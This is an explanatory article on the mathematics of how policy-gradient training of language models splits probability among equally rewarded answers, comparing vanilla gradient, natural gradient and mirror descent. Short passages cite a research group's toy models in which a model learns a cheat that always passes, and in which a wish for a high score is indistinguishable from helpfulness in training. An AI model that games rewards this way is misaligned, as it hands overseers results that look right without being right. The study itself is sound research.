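# How softmax policy gradient divides probability among equally rewarded outputs

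## Softmax policies, equal rewards and what the objective leaves open

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes answers like the right ones more probable. Many problems have more than one answer that passes. For example, a pair of equations can be solved by substitution or elimination, and a program that checks only the final numbers gives both solutions full marks. Training should raise the probability of solving the problem, but the marks don't determine how much of that probability should go to each method.

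In practice, the update rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the model, determines how probability is divided among equally rewarded answers. In the simplest mathematical setting, vanilla policy gradient (which follows the gradient of expected reward with respect to the model's parameters) widens the lead of whichever correct answer starts out more likely. Natural gradient and mirror descent, which measure step size by how much the distribution changes, keep the correct answers in their starting proportions. Experiments are needed to establish whether real language models behave this way in training.

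### One prompt, three outputs

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a policy that takes a prompt and assigns a probability to each possible complete response, called an output. Each output receives a single reward. Real models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities.

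Suppose a policy can give only three outputs on a prompt. A and B are correct, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and C is incorrect, with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical checker that assigns such rewards in mathematics. A rule-based program tidies up the model's answer, compares it with a reference answer using the algebra library SymPy, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

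The probabilities come from logits, which are unrestricted real numbers. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_y′)

Here π(y) is the probability of output y, θ_y is its logit, and the sum runs over all outputs. Logits of −1.61, −2.30 and −0.36 produce the probabilities in the example. Adding the same constant to all three doesn't change the probabilities. A policy with one free logit per output is called a tabular softmax policy. Theorists like it because the outputs share no parameters, so changes in A's probability can't be a side effect of how the network treats similar text. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) is an earlier analysis of learning in such policies.

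Three quantities describe how the example policy treats its correct outputs. The correct mass, Z, is their total probability, 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is how often the policy is right. The within-correct distribution, q, is each correct output's probability divided by Z, so q(A) = 2/3 and q(B) = 1/3. The log-ratio measures how the policy divides Z between A and B. It is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, ln 2 or about 0.69, and it equals the difference between their logits. With only three outputs, Z and the log-ratio determine the whole policy.

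### Many optimal policies

The usual training objective is expected reward, the average reward over all outputs, weighted by their probability under the policy. In the example this is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, which is Z again. Under a binary reward, expected reward equals the total probability of the correct outputs, however many outputs there are.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state the consequence as a theorem. Any policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs is a stationary point of the objective, a point where the objective offers no slope to climb. Their proof establishes something stronger than that wording. Expected reward is linear in the output probabilities and cannot exceed 1, and every such policy reaches 1, so every such policy is a global maximum. In the example, giving everything to A is optimal. So is an even split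 between A and B, and so is any other division that leaves C with nothing. (A softmax policy with finite logits never quite arrives, since an exponential is never zero, but it can come as close as one likes to any of these.)

Different ways of dividing probability between equally rewarded outputs also give the same expected reward when it is well below its maximum. If the first two of three outputs have equal rewards, probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 have the same expected reward as 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7, or as 0.29, 0.01 and 0.7.

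Training can change how probability is divided between A and B, even though moving probability between them doesn't change expected reward. Gradient ascent adjusts the logits, and the change in logits that raises Z fastest can also shift the log-ratio of A to B.

### Why the division matters

How probability is divided among equally rewarded outputs does not affect reward on the training prompt. It also does not affect pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, because pass@k on a single prompt depends only on Z. The division matters when conditions change or when someone cares about more than the reward.

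Lochab and colleagues consider a change that makes some correct outputs unusable. Suppose the policy has already dropped C, and the change removes either A or B, whichever has more probability. A policy that gave everything to A keeps no probability on correct outputs, one that kept the original two-to-one proportions keeps a third, and one that split evenly keeps half. They prove in general that the uniform division is the only one that maximises the probability left on correct outputs in the worst case. The result depends on assuming the worst case, because if the change removed one correct output at random, each with equal chance, the expected loss would be the same under every division.

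Researchers can also roughly count the variety among solutions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from the open model Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They grouped responses by route, meaning the representation of the problem and the key mechanism, and ignored differences in notation or arithmetic. The mean number of distinct routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model's responses used three routes, while all 16 of the trained model's responses used the same one. The count also includes wrong answers, so some of the fall could come from losing routes that never worked. The result is a reason to take the question seriously, but it does not yet measure q.

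Some behaviours do not affect the reward. In a 2026 post, Geodesic, a research group interested in how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, gives the example of an AI system that can complete a coding task while feeling happy or while feeling distressed. The reward depends only on the task, so both earn the same. If training amplifies whichever behaviour is initially more likely, a mild initial tendency towards distress could become dominant. Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives, since a wish to help the user and a wish for a high score can produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Geodesic states that these are toy models and do not prove that language models behave this way.

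### Advantages, GRPO and the KL penalty

Training algorithms generally use the advantage instead of the raw reward. The advantage is an output's reward minus a baseline, usually the policy's average reward on the prompt. In the example, the average is 0.3, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.7 and C has −0.3.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, estimates the baseline from samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less resource-intensive alternative to PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second large network to predict the baseline. GRPO draws a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in DeepSeekMath), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage, which is applied to every token in that output. If a group of ten happens to match the example exactly, with two copies of A, one of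 B and seven of C, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each correct copy then has an advantage of about 1.53 and each incorrect copy about −0.65.

A and B tie again, because a binary check gives every correct output in a group the same reward and therefore the same advantage. DeepSeekMath itself scored outputs with a learned reward model, which can give two correct solutions slightly different scores. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the tie, since it multiplies every advantage on the prompt by the same factor, but it changes how much each prompt counts relative to others. Olmo 3 dropped the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

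The KL penalty can break it. This is a term that charges the policy for diverging from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the outputs that the current policy gives, where π_ref is the reference policy. Let the starting policy in the example be the reference, and compare two policies that both earn an expected reward of 0.9:

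- A at 0.60, B at 0.30 and C at 0.10, with a divergence of about 0.79;
- A at 0.85, B at 0.05 and C at 0.10, with a divergence of about 1.00.

Any positive β favours the policy that kept A and B at two to one. More generally, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy under the penalty is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward, so equally rewarded outputs keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. This preference can be weak. At β = 0.04, the difference in penalty between the two policies above is equivalent to about 0.008 of reward.

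GRPO implementations differ on whether to include the KL term. The standard implementation includes it in the loss, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The Olmo 3 team removed it, called the removal common practice, and reported that training stayed stable without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a corrected estimate of the KL term for use in GRPO. Huang and colleagues count KL regularisation as widely used, but find little consensus among leading open models on core algorithmic choices.

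If a recipe has no KL penalty or other term that favours one division, the starting point and the update rule together determine which optimal policy results. Even with a penalty, the policy at a given training step can be far from the best policy under the objective. Huang and colleagues construct a one-prompt case, with a tabular softmax policy and exact gradients, in which the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small while expected reward keeps rising. A KL penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy does not prevent this. Their case needs intermediate rewards, since under a binary reward a rise in expected reward is a rise in Z, but it shows why the course of training should not be inferred from the objective alone.

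### Three claims about the likelier output

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims about A, the more likely correct output, and B, the less likely one. The first is absolute gain, which means A's probability rises by more than B's. The second is proportional gain, which means A's probability grows by a larger factor than B's, so the log-ratio of A to B rises. The third and strongest is full concentration, which means A ends up with all the probability on correct outputs and q(B) goes to zero.

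This table shows the differences in numbers. Every row after the first has an expected reward of 0.6, so those rows are all equally good under the objective.

| Policy | A | B | C | A divided by B | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| A gains more in absolute terms, less in proportion | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Both grow in equal proportion | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
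| A gains more in proportion | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| A holds all the correct mass (limiting case) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | unbounded | unbounded |

When both probabilities double, A gains 0.2 and B gains 0.1. A gains more only because it started with a higher probability. A can even gain more in absolute terms while its probability shrinks relative to B's, as in the second row. So "rich-get-richer" is a fitting name for proportional gain and full concentration, but not for absolute gain.

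A likelier output turns up in more samples and so receives more reinforcement, but this alone does not increase its probability relative to that of an equally rewarded output. If output A is twice as likely as output B and therefore receives twice the boost in probability, the ratio stays at two to one. Lochab and colleagues prove a version of the premise, showing that a correct output's expected contribution to the gradient scales with its current probability. Whether the ratio grows depends on how the update acts on the logits. They analyze this too, and find that the expected log-ratio grows in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities.

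*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies a softmax over fixed component policies instead of single outputs, trained by continuous gradient ascent on expected reward. Components that earn less than the best reward lose all their weight in the long run, which in the three-output example means that Z goes to 1. Separately, among components that tie for the best reward, the ratio of an initially heavier one to a lighter one strictly increases (proportional gain). This does not by itself imply full concentration, because a ratio can increase forever and still stay below a finite limit. Cheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in their own model of strategy selection without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that had the largest initial probability. In the three-output example,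 that would take A to 1 and B to 0. Whether this happens depends on how fast the log-ratio grows as C disappears.

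## Exact vanilla policy gradient: why the likelier correct output pulls ahead

An exact update uses the full expectation over outputs, so it has no randomness. For a tabular softmax policy, this makes it possible to calculate by hand how the probabilities change during training, including how far A's pulls ahead of B's as C's approaches zero.

### How each logit moves

Raising output i's logit slightly raises its probability at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other output's probability, π_j, at the rate π_iπ_j. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives the slope of expected reward with respect to that logit:

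∂Z/∂θ_i = π_i(r_i − Z)

Here r_i is the output's reward, so r_i − Z is its advantage. Vanilla policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to this slope. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives the same update rule. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. In the example, A's logit rises at 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, B's at 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and C's falls at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

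A and B have the same advantage, so the difference in speed comes entirely from their probabilities. Raising the logit of a rare output adds little to expected reward, so its gradient is small.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so equal increases in A's and B's logits would multiply both probabilities by the same factor and keep their ratio at two to one. A's logit rises by twice as much as B's, so its probability grows by a larger factor. After one step of size 1, A has a probability of about 0.254 and B about 0.119, and the ratio has risen to 2.15.

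### The growth law

The log-ratio of two outputs is the difference between their logits, so its speed is the difference between their speeds. For two correct outputs, i and j, this gives the growth law:

d/dt ln(π_i/π_j) = (1 − Z)(π_i − π_j)

Time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, in the limit of small steps. The log-ratio grows as long as incorrect outputs still have some probability (Z is below 1) and i is more likely than j. In the example, its initial growth rate is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the law for two outputs with any rewards. The rate is then one output's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the other.

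Geodesic proves from this law that the ratio strictly increases when i starts ahead. Suppose that j later draws level. Until the first moment when they are level, i is ahead, so both factors in the law are positive and the log-ratio rises from a positive starting value. But the log-ratio must be zero when they are level, so j can never catch up. The result also holds for finite steps, because an exact update with step size η adds η(1 − Z)(π_i − π_j) to the log-ratio, which is positive whenever i leads.

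The same product of probability and advantage can favour a likelier output that earns slightly less. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* includes a case with three outputs, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to the best one after 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities are swapped, the second output's logit initially rises more than four times as fast as the first's, and the policy takes more than 7,000 iterations to escape the inferior output.

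Geodesic makes the same point with a task where an honest method succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always works. If the cheat starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest method first and moves to the cheat only with much more training. In both cases the difference in reward eventually reverses the early lead, whereas the lead persists when the rewards are exactly equal.

### A difference that stays constant

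Barzdukas and colleagues prove the strict increase by another route, which also makes it possible to calculate the size of the lead. Instead of each logit they track v_i = exp(−θ_i), which falls as the logit rises. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, then π_i = 1/(v_i S), and the speed of v_i is:

dv_i/dt = −v_i π_i(r_i − Z) = −(r_i − Z)/S

The output's own probability has cancelled out. Every correct output's v falls at the same speed, (1 − Z)/S, so the difference between any two of them never changes:

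exp(−θ_B) − exp(−θ_A) = constant

The ratio of A's probability to B's is v_B/v_A, which equals 1 + (v_B − v_A)/v_A. The difference v_B − v_A is fixed and v_A keeps falling, so the ratio keeps rising.

They use the same variables to prove that components earning less than the best reward lose all their weight. For a worse component k and a best component j, the difference v_k − v_j grows by the reward gap times the integral of 1/S over time. If that integral is infinite, v_k goes to infinity and k's weight goes to zero.

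Most of the proof shows that the integral is infinite. If it were finite, every v would settle at a finite limit. At least one of these limits must be zero, since otherwise all the logits would settle with every weight still positive, which is impossible when rewards differ. But a v that goes to zero can't shrink faster than 1/t, so S can't grow faster than t, and the integral of 1/S is infinite after all. So in the three-output example, C's probability goes to zero.

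### The worked example

Setting each logit to the logarithm of its probability gives v_A = 1/0.2 = 5 and v_B = 1/0.1 = 10, so the constant difference is 5. There is a second constant. The speeds of the three logits add up to zero (0.14 + 0.07 − 0.21), so their sum never changes, and neither does the product v_A v_B v_C, which is about 71.43. With x standing for v_A, the two constants together give:

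Z/(1 − Z) = 71.43(2x + 5) / (x²(x + 5)²)

Each value of Z corresponds to one value of x, and therefore to one policy. The figures below are a new calculation from this equation and have no published source.

| Z | A | B | C | A divided by B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.355 | 0.145 | 0.500 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.579 | 0.171 | 0.250 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
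| 0.90 | 0.751 | 0.149 | 0.100 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.925 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 14.2 | 62 |
| 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 42.8 | 530 |

B's probability rises to a peak of about 0.171, when Z is close to 0.75, and then falls. At Z = 0.9 it is still 0.149, about 50% higher than at the start. An experimenter who compared B's probability before and after a run ending there would see an improvement, even though the ratio of A's probability to B's had grown from 2:1 to 5:1.

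A's lead over B at a given Z also depends on their starting probabilities. If A and B start at 0.02 and 0.01, still two to one, the ratio at Z = 0.9 is about 15.8 instead of 5.0, because Z has further to rise and the ratio grows throughout. All else being equal, prompts that the model rarely solves at first should end up with a more lopsided split between correct outputs than prompts it often solves, at the same final success rate.

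A's lead over B also grows with the number of incorrect outputs. If C's 0.7 is divided equally among seven incorrect outputs, the ratio at Z = 0.9 is about 19, and B has fallen to 0.045. Each incorrect logit now falls slowly because its output has a probability of only 0.1 at the start. More of the increase in Z therefore has to come from the correct logits rising, and A's rises faster than B's. As the 0.7 is divided among more and more outputs, the ratio at Z = 0.9 approaches about 32. A language model has a vast number of possible wrong answers, so the three-output example probably understates the effect, at least within the tabular model.

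If A and B start with equal probabilities, the growth law gives a rate of zero, so they stay equal. The tie is unstable because any small difference grows. Sinha and colleagues say that random initialisation or sampling noise breaks ties immediately in practice. But with exact updates, a small difference grows very slowly. Starting from A at 0.151, B at 0.149 and C at 0.7, the ratio of A to B is only about 1.19 when Z reaches 0.999. It reaches two to one when about one output in 68,000 is still incorrect. So when a near-tie breaks early in a real run, much of the cause must be something other than the exact gradient.

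### How slowly the leader takes everything

Barzdukas and colleagues do not determine how the best components end up sharing the weight. The final split follows from a short additional argument, which uses the fact that the sum of the logits stays constant.

Their proposition implies that every incorrect output's logit goes to minus infinity. The sum of all the logits is fixed, so at least one correct output's logit must go to plus infinity, and its v must go to zero. The leader has the smallest v of all the correct outputs, so its v goes to zero too. Every other correct output's v exceeds the leader's by a fixed amount, so it settles at a positive value. The ratio of the leader's probability to any other correct output's therefore grows without limit. If several outputs tie exactly for the lead, they share the probability equally. Probability therefore concentrates fully for the tabular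 softmax policy with exact gradients, which agrees with what Cheng and colleagues claim for their own model.

Incorrect outputs do the opposite. For two of them, k and l, the law becomes:

d/dt ln(π_k/π_l) = −Z(π_k − π_l)

Of two incorrect outputs, the likelier one loses probability faster, so their probabilities become more equal. The difference between their v values is again constant, but both values are rising, so their ratio approaches 1. For example, incorrect outputs with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 have v values of 2 and 5, a ratio of 2.5. When these values have risen to 12 and 15, the ratio is 1.25. Vanilla policy gradient thus concentrates probability among the correct outputs and evens it out among the incorrect ones.

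This makes it reasonable to estimate the speed of concentration by assuming m equally likely incorrect outputs. Late in training, A's logit is rising, B's has almost stopped, and the incorrect logits share the fall that balances A's rise. Each incorrect logit falls by 1/m for every unit that A's rises, so the remaining error, 1 − Z, shrinks by a factor of e^(1 + 1/m) while the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of e. The ratio therefore grows as:

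(1 − Z)^(−m/(m + 1))

With a single incorrect output, the power is −1/2, so cutting the error tenfold multiplies the ratio by about 3.2. This is close to the threefold increase in the table, from 14.2 to 42.8. As the number of incorrect outputs grows, the power approaches −1 and the same cut multiplies the ratio by nearly ten.

The error, meaning the shortfall in expected reward, shrinks slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that after t steps the error is at most a constant divided by t. When there is only one best output, the paper also proves that the error can't shrink faster than 1/t. For a binary reward, the lower bound is 1/(6t) once t is large. The constant in the upper bound depends on the lowest probability the best output reaches during training, or the lowest total probability if there are several best outputs. The late-training estimate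 has the same rate, with an error of about m/((m + 1)t), where t now measures time instead of steps.

Together, the two rates imply that B's probability falls roughly as t^(−1/2) when there is one incorrect output and almost as 1/t when there are many. In the three-output example, reducing B from 0.023 to about 0.0023 takes about a hundred times as long as it took to reach 0.023. Probability concentrates fully on one output only in the limit, and a finite run in this example would stop well short of that. B also takes longer to become negligible than the incorrect outputs do, and at Z = 0.999 it is still more than twenty times as likely as C.

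### Objectives that follow the same path

Changing the objective might seem an obvious way to protect B. One alternative is to maximise ln Z, the log-probability of being correct. Another is to maximise pass@k, which on one prompt is 1 − (1 − Z)^k for k independent attempts. Both are increasing functions of Z, and the chain rule shows what happens to any such function F:

∇F(Z) = F′(Z)∇Z

The gradient points in the same direction as before and differs only in length, so with small steps the policy goes through the same sequence of distributions at a different speed. If training starts from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, A is five times as likely as B when Z reaches 0.9, whichever of these objectives is used.

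GRPO also follows this path on average if it makes one update per batch and uses no KL penalty and no clipping (a limit on how much one update may change a probability). If a group of G outputs contains K correct ones, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each correct output an advantage of √((G − K)/K) and each incorrect one an advantage of −√(K/(G − K)).

Given K, the expected contribution of the correct outputs depends only on the average of ∇ln π over the distribution q, and the incorrect outputs contribute the corresponding average over incorrect outputs. The average of ∇ln π over all the policy's outputs is always zero, so either of these averages determines the other, and both are multiples of ∇Z. The expected update works out as c(Z)∇Z, with:

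c(Z) = E[√(K(G − K))] / (G Z(1 − Z))

The expectation is over K, and c(Z) is positive for any group of two or more. For large groups, c(Z) is close to 1/√(Z(1 − Z)). Without the division by the standard deviation, c(Z) is the constant (G − 1)/G. RLOO compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in the group. Geodesic notes that this version of GRPO matches RLOO up to a constant factor, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

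The table shows the speed of each objective or update relative to plain expected reward. Like the derivation, the figures are calculated here.

| | Z = 0.3 | Z = 0.9 | Z = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ln Z | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| pass@8 | 0.66 | 0.0000008 | less than a trillionth |
| GRPO with large groups | 2.2 | 3.3 | 10 |

When the objective is pass@8, the policy almost stops changing before Z reaches 0.9. A run of fixed length would therefore end with a smaller gap between A and B, but only because Z had also stopped increasing. By contrast, GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the late stage, when most of the concentration happens.

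The chain rule holds for any model, so the gradients of these objectives on a single prompt are parallel for a neural network too, but the growth law is specific to independent logits. When several prompts share parameters, the speeds weight each prompt's contribution to the update, so the objectives can lead to different policies. Even on one prompt, the GRPO result describes only the average update, and individual sampled updates vary around that average.

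### Maximum likelihood with two correct actions

An objective that depends on more than Z can divide probability differently among the correct outputs. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) compares two objectives for a policy with two correct actions. REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient, maximises Z = π_1 + π_2, while maximum likelihood maximises ln π_1 + ln π_2. The policy is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which for a fixed input acts like a tabular policy with a rescaled step size.

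Under maximum likelihood, a correct action's logit changes at a rate of 1 − 2π_i and an incorrect action's at −2π_i. In the running example, A's logit rises at 0.6, B's rises at 0.8, and C's falls at 1.4. The log-ratio of A to B changes at −2(π_A − π_B), so the rarer output catches up and the policy approaches an even split between A and B.

Nguyen and colleagues check this in a small simulation with 50 actions, a random five-dimensional input and a learning rate of 0.5. When the starting distribution is nearly uniform, REINFORCE and maximum likelihood both raise the probability of both correct actions, although maximum likelihood makes much larger changes. When the starting distribution has a few strong peaks, maximum likelihood gives the two correct actions equal probability after ten iterations, while REINFORCE gives more probability to the one that started out more likely. Nguyen and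 colleagues predict that further updates would strengthen this preference until the policy collapses, which agrees with the limit derived above.

The likelier correct action is certain to gain probability, as they say, because its logit always rises fastest. Their claim that the rarer one will lose probability is too strong in general, since B gains probability in the worked example until Z is about 0.75.

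The even split depends on the data as well as the logarithm. This form of maximum likelihood requires knowing both correct answers in advance and counts each once. If the data contained A twice for every B, the same method would converge to a two-to-one split in favour of A. The logarithm must also apply to each answer separately. Maximising ln(π_1 + π_2) is the same as maximising ln Z, which returns the policy to the path where A pulls ahead.

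### Does the objective or the update cause the collapse?

Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse onto a few outcomes follows from the objective of maximising expected return itself, regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. They propose dividing each reward by the outcome's probability.

Other algorithms can maximise the same objective without increasing the ratio of A to B, so the claim about algorithms is false for outputs with equal rewards. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient conserves the ratios between the best components. Another method adjusts the probabilities directly instead of the logits. The slope of expected reward is then the same for A and B, so the steepest ascent that keeps the total at 1 takes probability from C and gives equal amounts to A and B. The policy moves from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.55, 0.45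 and 0, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2. All three methods reach the maximum expected reward of 1, but only vanilla policy gradient on softmax logits increases the ratio.

When rewards are equal, an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, removes collapse entirely. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, with a bonus of weight τ, exact softmax policy gradient converges to probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ). Equally rewarded outputs therefore end up equally likely for any positive τ. Sinha and colleagues' claim that such terms only soften collapse also fails in this setting, though they could fairly reply that the bonus changes the objective.

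Their account of the speed also has problems. They say in the abstract that the log-ratio evolves linearly in the difference between rewards. Outputs with equal rewards would then keep their ratio, which is true under natural gradient but contradicts their own theorem. In interpreting the theorem, they say that the log-ratio grows linearly with time, and so the ratio grows exponentially. But for equally rewarded outputs, the log-ratio's growth rate cannot exceed 1 − Z, which shrinks towards zero. In the worked example the rate falls from about 0.105 at Z = 0.5 to 0.009 at Z = 0.99, and in the long run the ratio grows only as the square root of time.

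Their argument is stronger when rewards differ. Maximising expected return then favours putting all the probability on the single best outcome, even if others are almost as good, and any algorithm that reaches the maximum will do so. Their theorem is also correct for gradient ascent on softmax logits, the case it covers. In a summary table at the end of the paper, they make the more modest claim that probability-weighted updates contribute to collapse, including when rewards are equal. The growth law supports this more modest claim.

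## Natural gradient and mirror descent: why relative probabilities stay fixed

In the tabular model, natural gradient and mirror descent with KL divergence keep A exactly twice as likely as B throughout training. Both lead to the same update, which multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor.

### A step that limits change in the policy

The mirror-descent update comes from a trade-off. Each new policy π′ should favour outputs with high advantages, but it should stay close to the current policy π. If KL divergence measures closeness and η is the step size, the new policy maximises:

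Σ π′(y)(r(y) − Z) − (1/η) KL(π′‖π)

Unlike the reference policy in GRPO's KL penalty, the reference point here usually moves at every step, because it is the current policy.

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each output's probability must be the same, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. This gives:

ln(π′(y)/π(y)) = η(r(y) − Z) + constant

Exponentiating both sides turns this into a multiplication, with N as the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

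π′(y) = π(y) exp(η(r(y) − Z)) / N

In the running example, a step of size 1 multiplies A's and B's probabilities by e^0.7, or about 2.01, and C's by e^−0.3, or about 0.74. Dividing by N gives new probabilities of 0.359, 0.179 and 0.462. A and B have the same advantage, so they get the same factor and their ratio stays at two to one. This holds for a step of any size.

For outputs with different rewards, the log-ratio of their probabilities changes by η(r_i − r_j) at each step, whatever those probabilities are. If an output with a reward of 1.0 starts out five times less likely than one with a reward of 0.9, the two become equally likely after (ln 5)/(0.1η), or about 16/η, steps.

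### The same update from the Fisher information

Natural gradient corrects the ordinary gradient using the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. For a small change δ in the logits, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about ½δᵀFδ. In a tabular softmax policy, the entry of F for outputs i and j is π_i(1 − π_i) if they are the same output and −π_iπ_j if they are different.

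The natural gradient is the direction d that solves Fd = ∇Z. Multiplying out the row for output i gives:

π_i(d_i − d̄) = π_i(r_i − Z)

Here d̄ is the average of d under the policy. The factor π_i cancels, and d_i = r_i − Z is a solution because the average advantage is zero. (Adding a constant to every d_i gives other solutions, but the resulting probabilities are the same.) Each logit therefore moves by η times its output's advantage, and exponentiating the logits gives the multiplicative update again. Asad, Babanezhad and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent*, also note that the two methods coincide in the tabular case.

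Vanilla gradient scales each logit's slope by the output's probability, so it hardly moves a rare output's logit, and A gains probability relative to the other rewarded output. Natural gradient cancels this factor. Raising a rare output's logit changes the distribution very little, so a method that limits change in the distribution can move that logit much further. In the example, dividing the vanilla slopes of 0.14, 0.07 and −0.21 by the outputs' probabilities gives their advantages, 0.7, 0.7 and −0.3.

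With very small steps, each probability changes at the rate π_i(r_i − Z), where Z is the average reward. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above average. Here fitness is reward, so equally rewarded outputs change at the same proportional rate and their relative probabilities stay fixed.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) also describe GRPO as a replicator flow and as natural-gradient ascent, but they find that probability concentrates on one correct mode (a recurring type of solution). This is compatible with relative probabilities staying fixed under natural gradient, because in their equations a correct mode's fitness depends on its share of the correct mass, so a larger share brings faster growth. Their natural gradient increases half the sum of the squared shares, which measures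 concentration. They are describing vanilla updates in the language of natural gradient, and their result agrees with the vanilla growth law.

### The worked example again

Under natural gradient, Z/(1 − Z) grows by a factor of e per unit of time. The table shows the policy as Z increases and, for comparison, B's probability under vanilla gradient at the same Z.

| Z | A | B | C | Time | B under vanilla gradient |
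|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.8 | 0.145 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.9 | 0.171 |
| 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 3.0 | 0.149 |
| 0.99 | 0.660 | 0.330 | 0.010 | 5.4 | 0.065 |
| 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 7.8 | 0.023 |

At Z = 0.9 the policy's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so B is twice as likely as it would be under vanilla policy gradient at the same success rate. B's probability keeps rising towards one third.

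In the limit, A has probability two thirds, B has one third and C has zero. This is the starting policy conditioned on success, the distribution that results from sampling the original policy and discarding every wrong output. The within-correct distribution q is the same at the end of training as at the start.

Making correct outputs rarer or adding incorrect ones widens A's lead under vanilla gradient, but here the ratio stays at 2.0. The incorrect outputs' probabilities also stay in the same proportion to one another.

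### The choice of distance

Mirror descent is a family of methods, most of which don't preserve probability ratios. Each method defines distance using a convex function called the mirror map. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (2026) shows that, for outputs that keep a positive probability, a step with a general map ψ changes ψ′(π) by the step size times the output's value, plus a constant shared by all of them. If two such outputs have equal rewards, the difference ψ′(π_i) − ψ′(π_j) therefore stays fixed.

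With KL divergence, ψ′ is a logarithm (plus a constant), so the conserved difference is the log-ratio. Other maps conserve other quantities. The table gives the limit of the running example under several maps, calculated from this condition. The last row uses the constant derived earlier for vanilla gradient. Vanilla gradient is also mirror descent, with squared Euclidean distance between logits.

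| Distance | What stays fixed for A and B | Final A | Final B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between probabilities | π_A − π_B | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| KL divergence | π_A/π_B | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Distance from the map −ln π | 1/π_B − 1/π_A | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Squared distance between logits | exp(−θ_B) − exp(−θ_A) | 1 | 0 |

All four methods maximise the same objective from the same starting point. The first narrows A's lead, the third widens it to just over five to one, and the fourth widens it without limit.

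Softmax policy mirror ascent, the method that Asad and colleagues propose, works on logits but does preserve ratios. Its mirror map is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The gradient of this map is the vector of probabilities, so the update adds the ordinary policy gradient to the probabilities instead of to the logits:

π′(y) = π(y)(1 + η(r(y) − Z))

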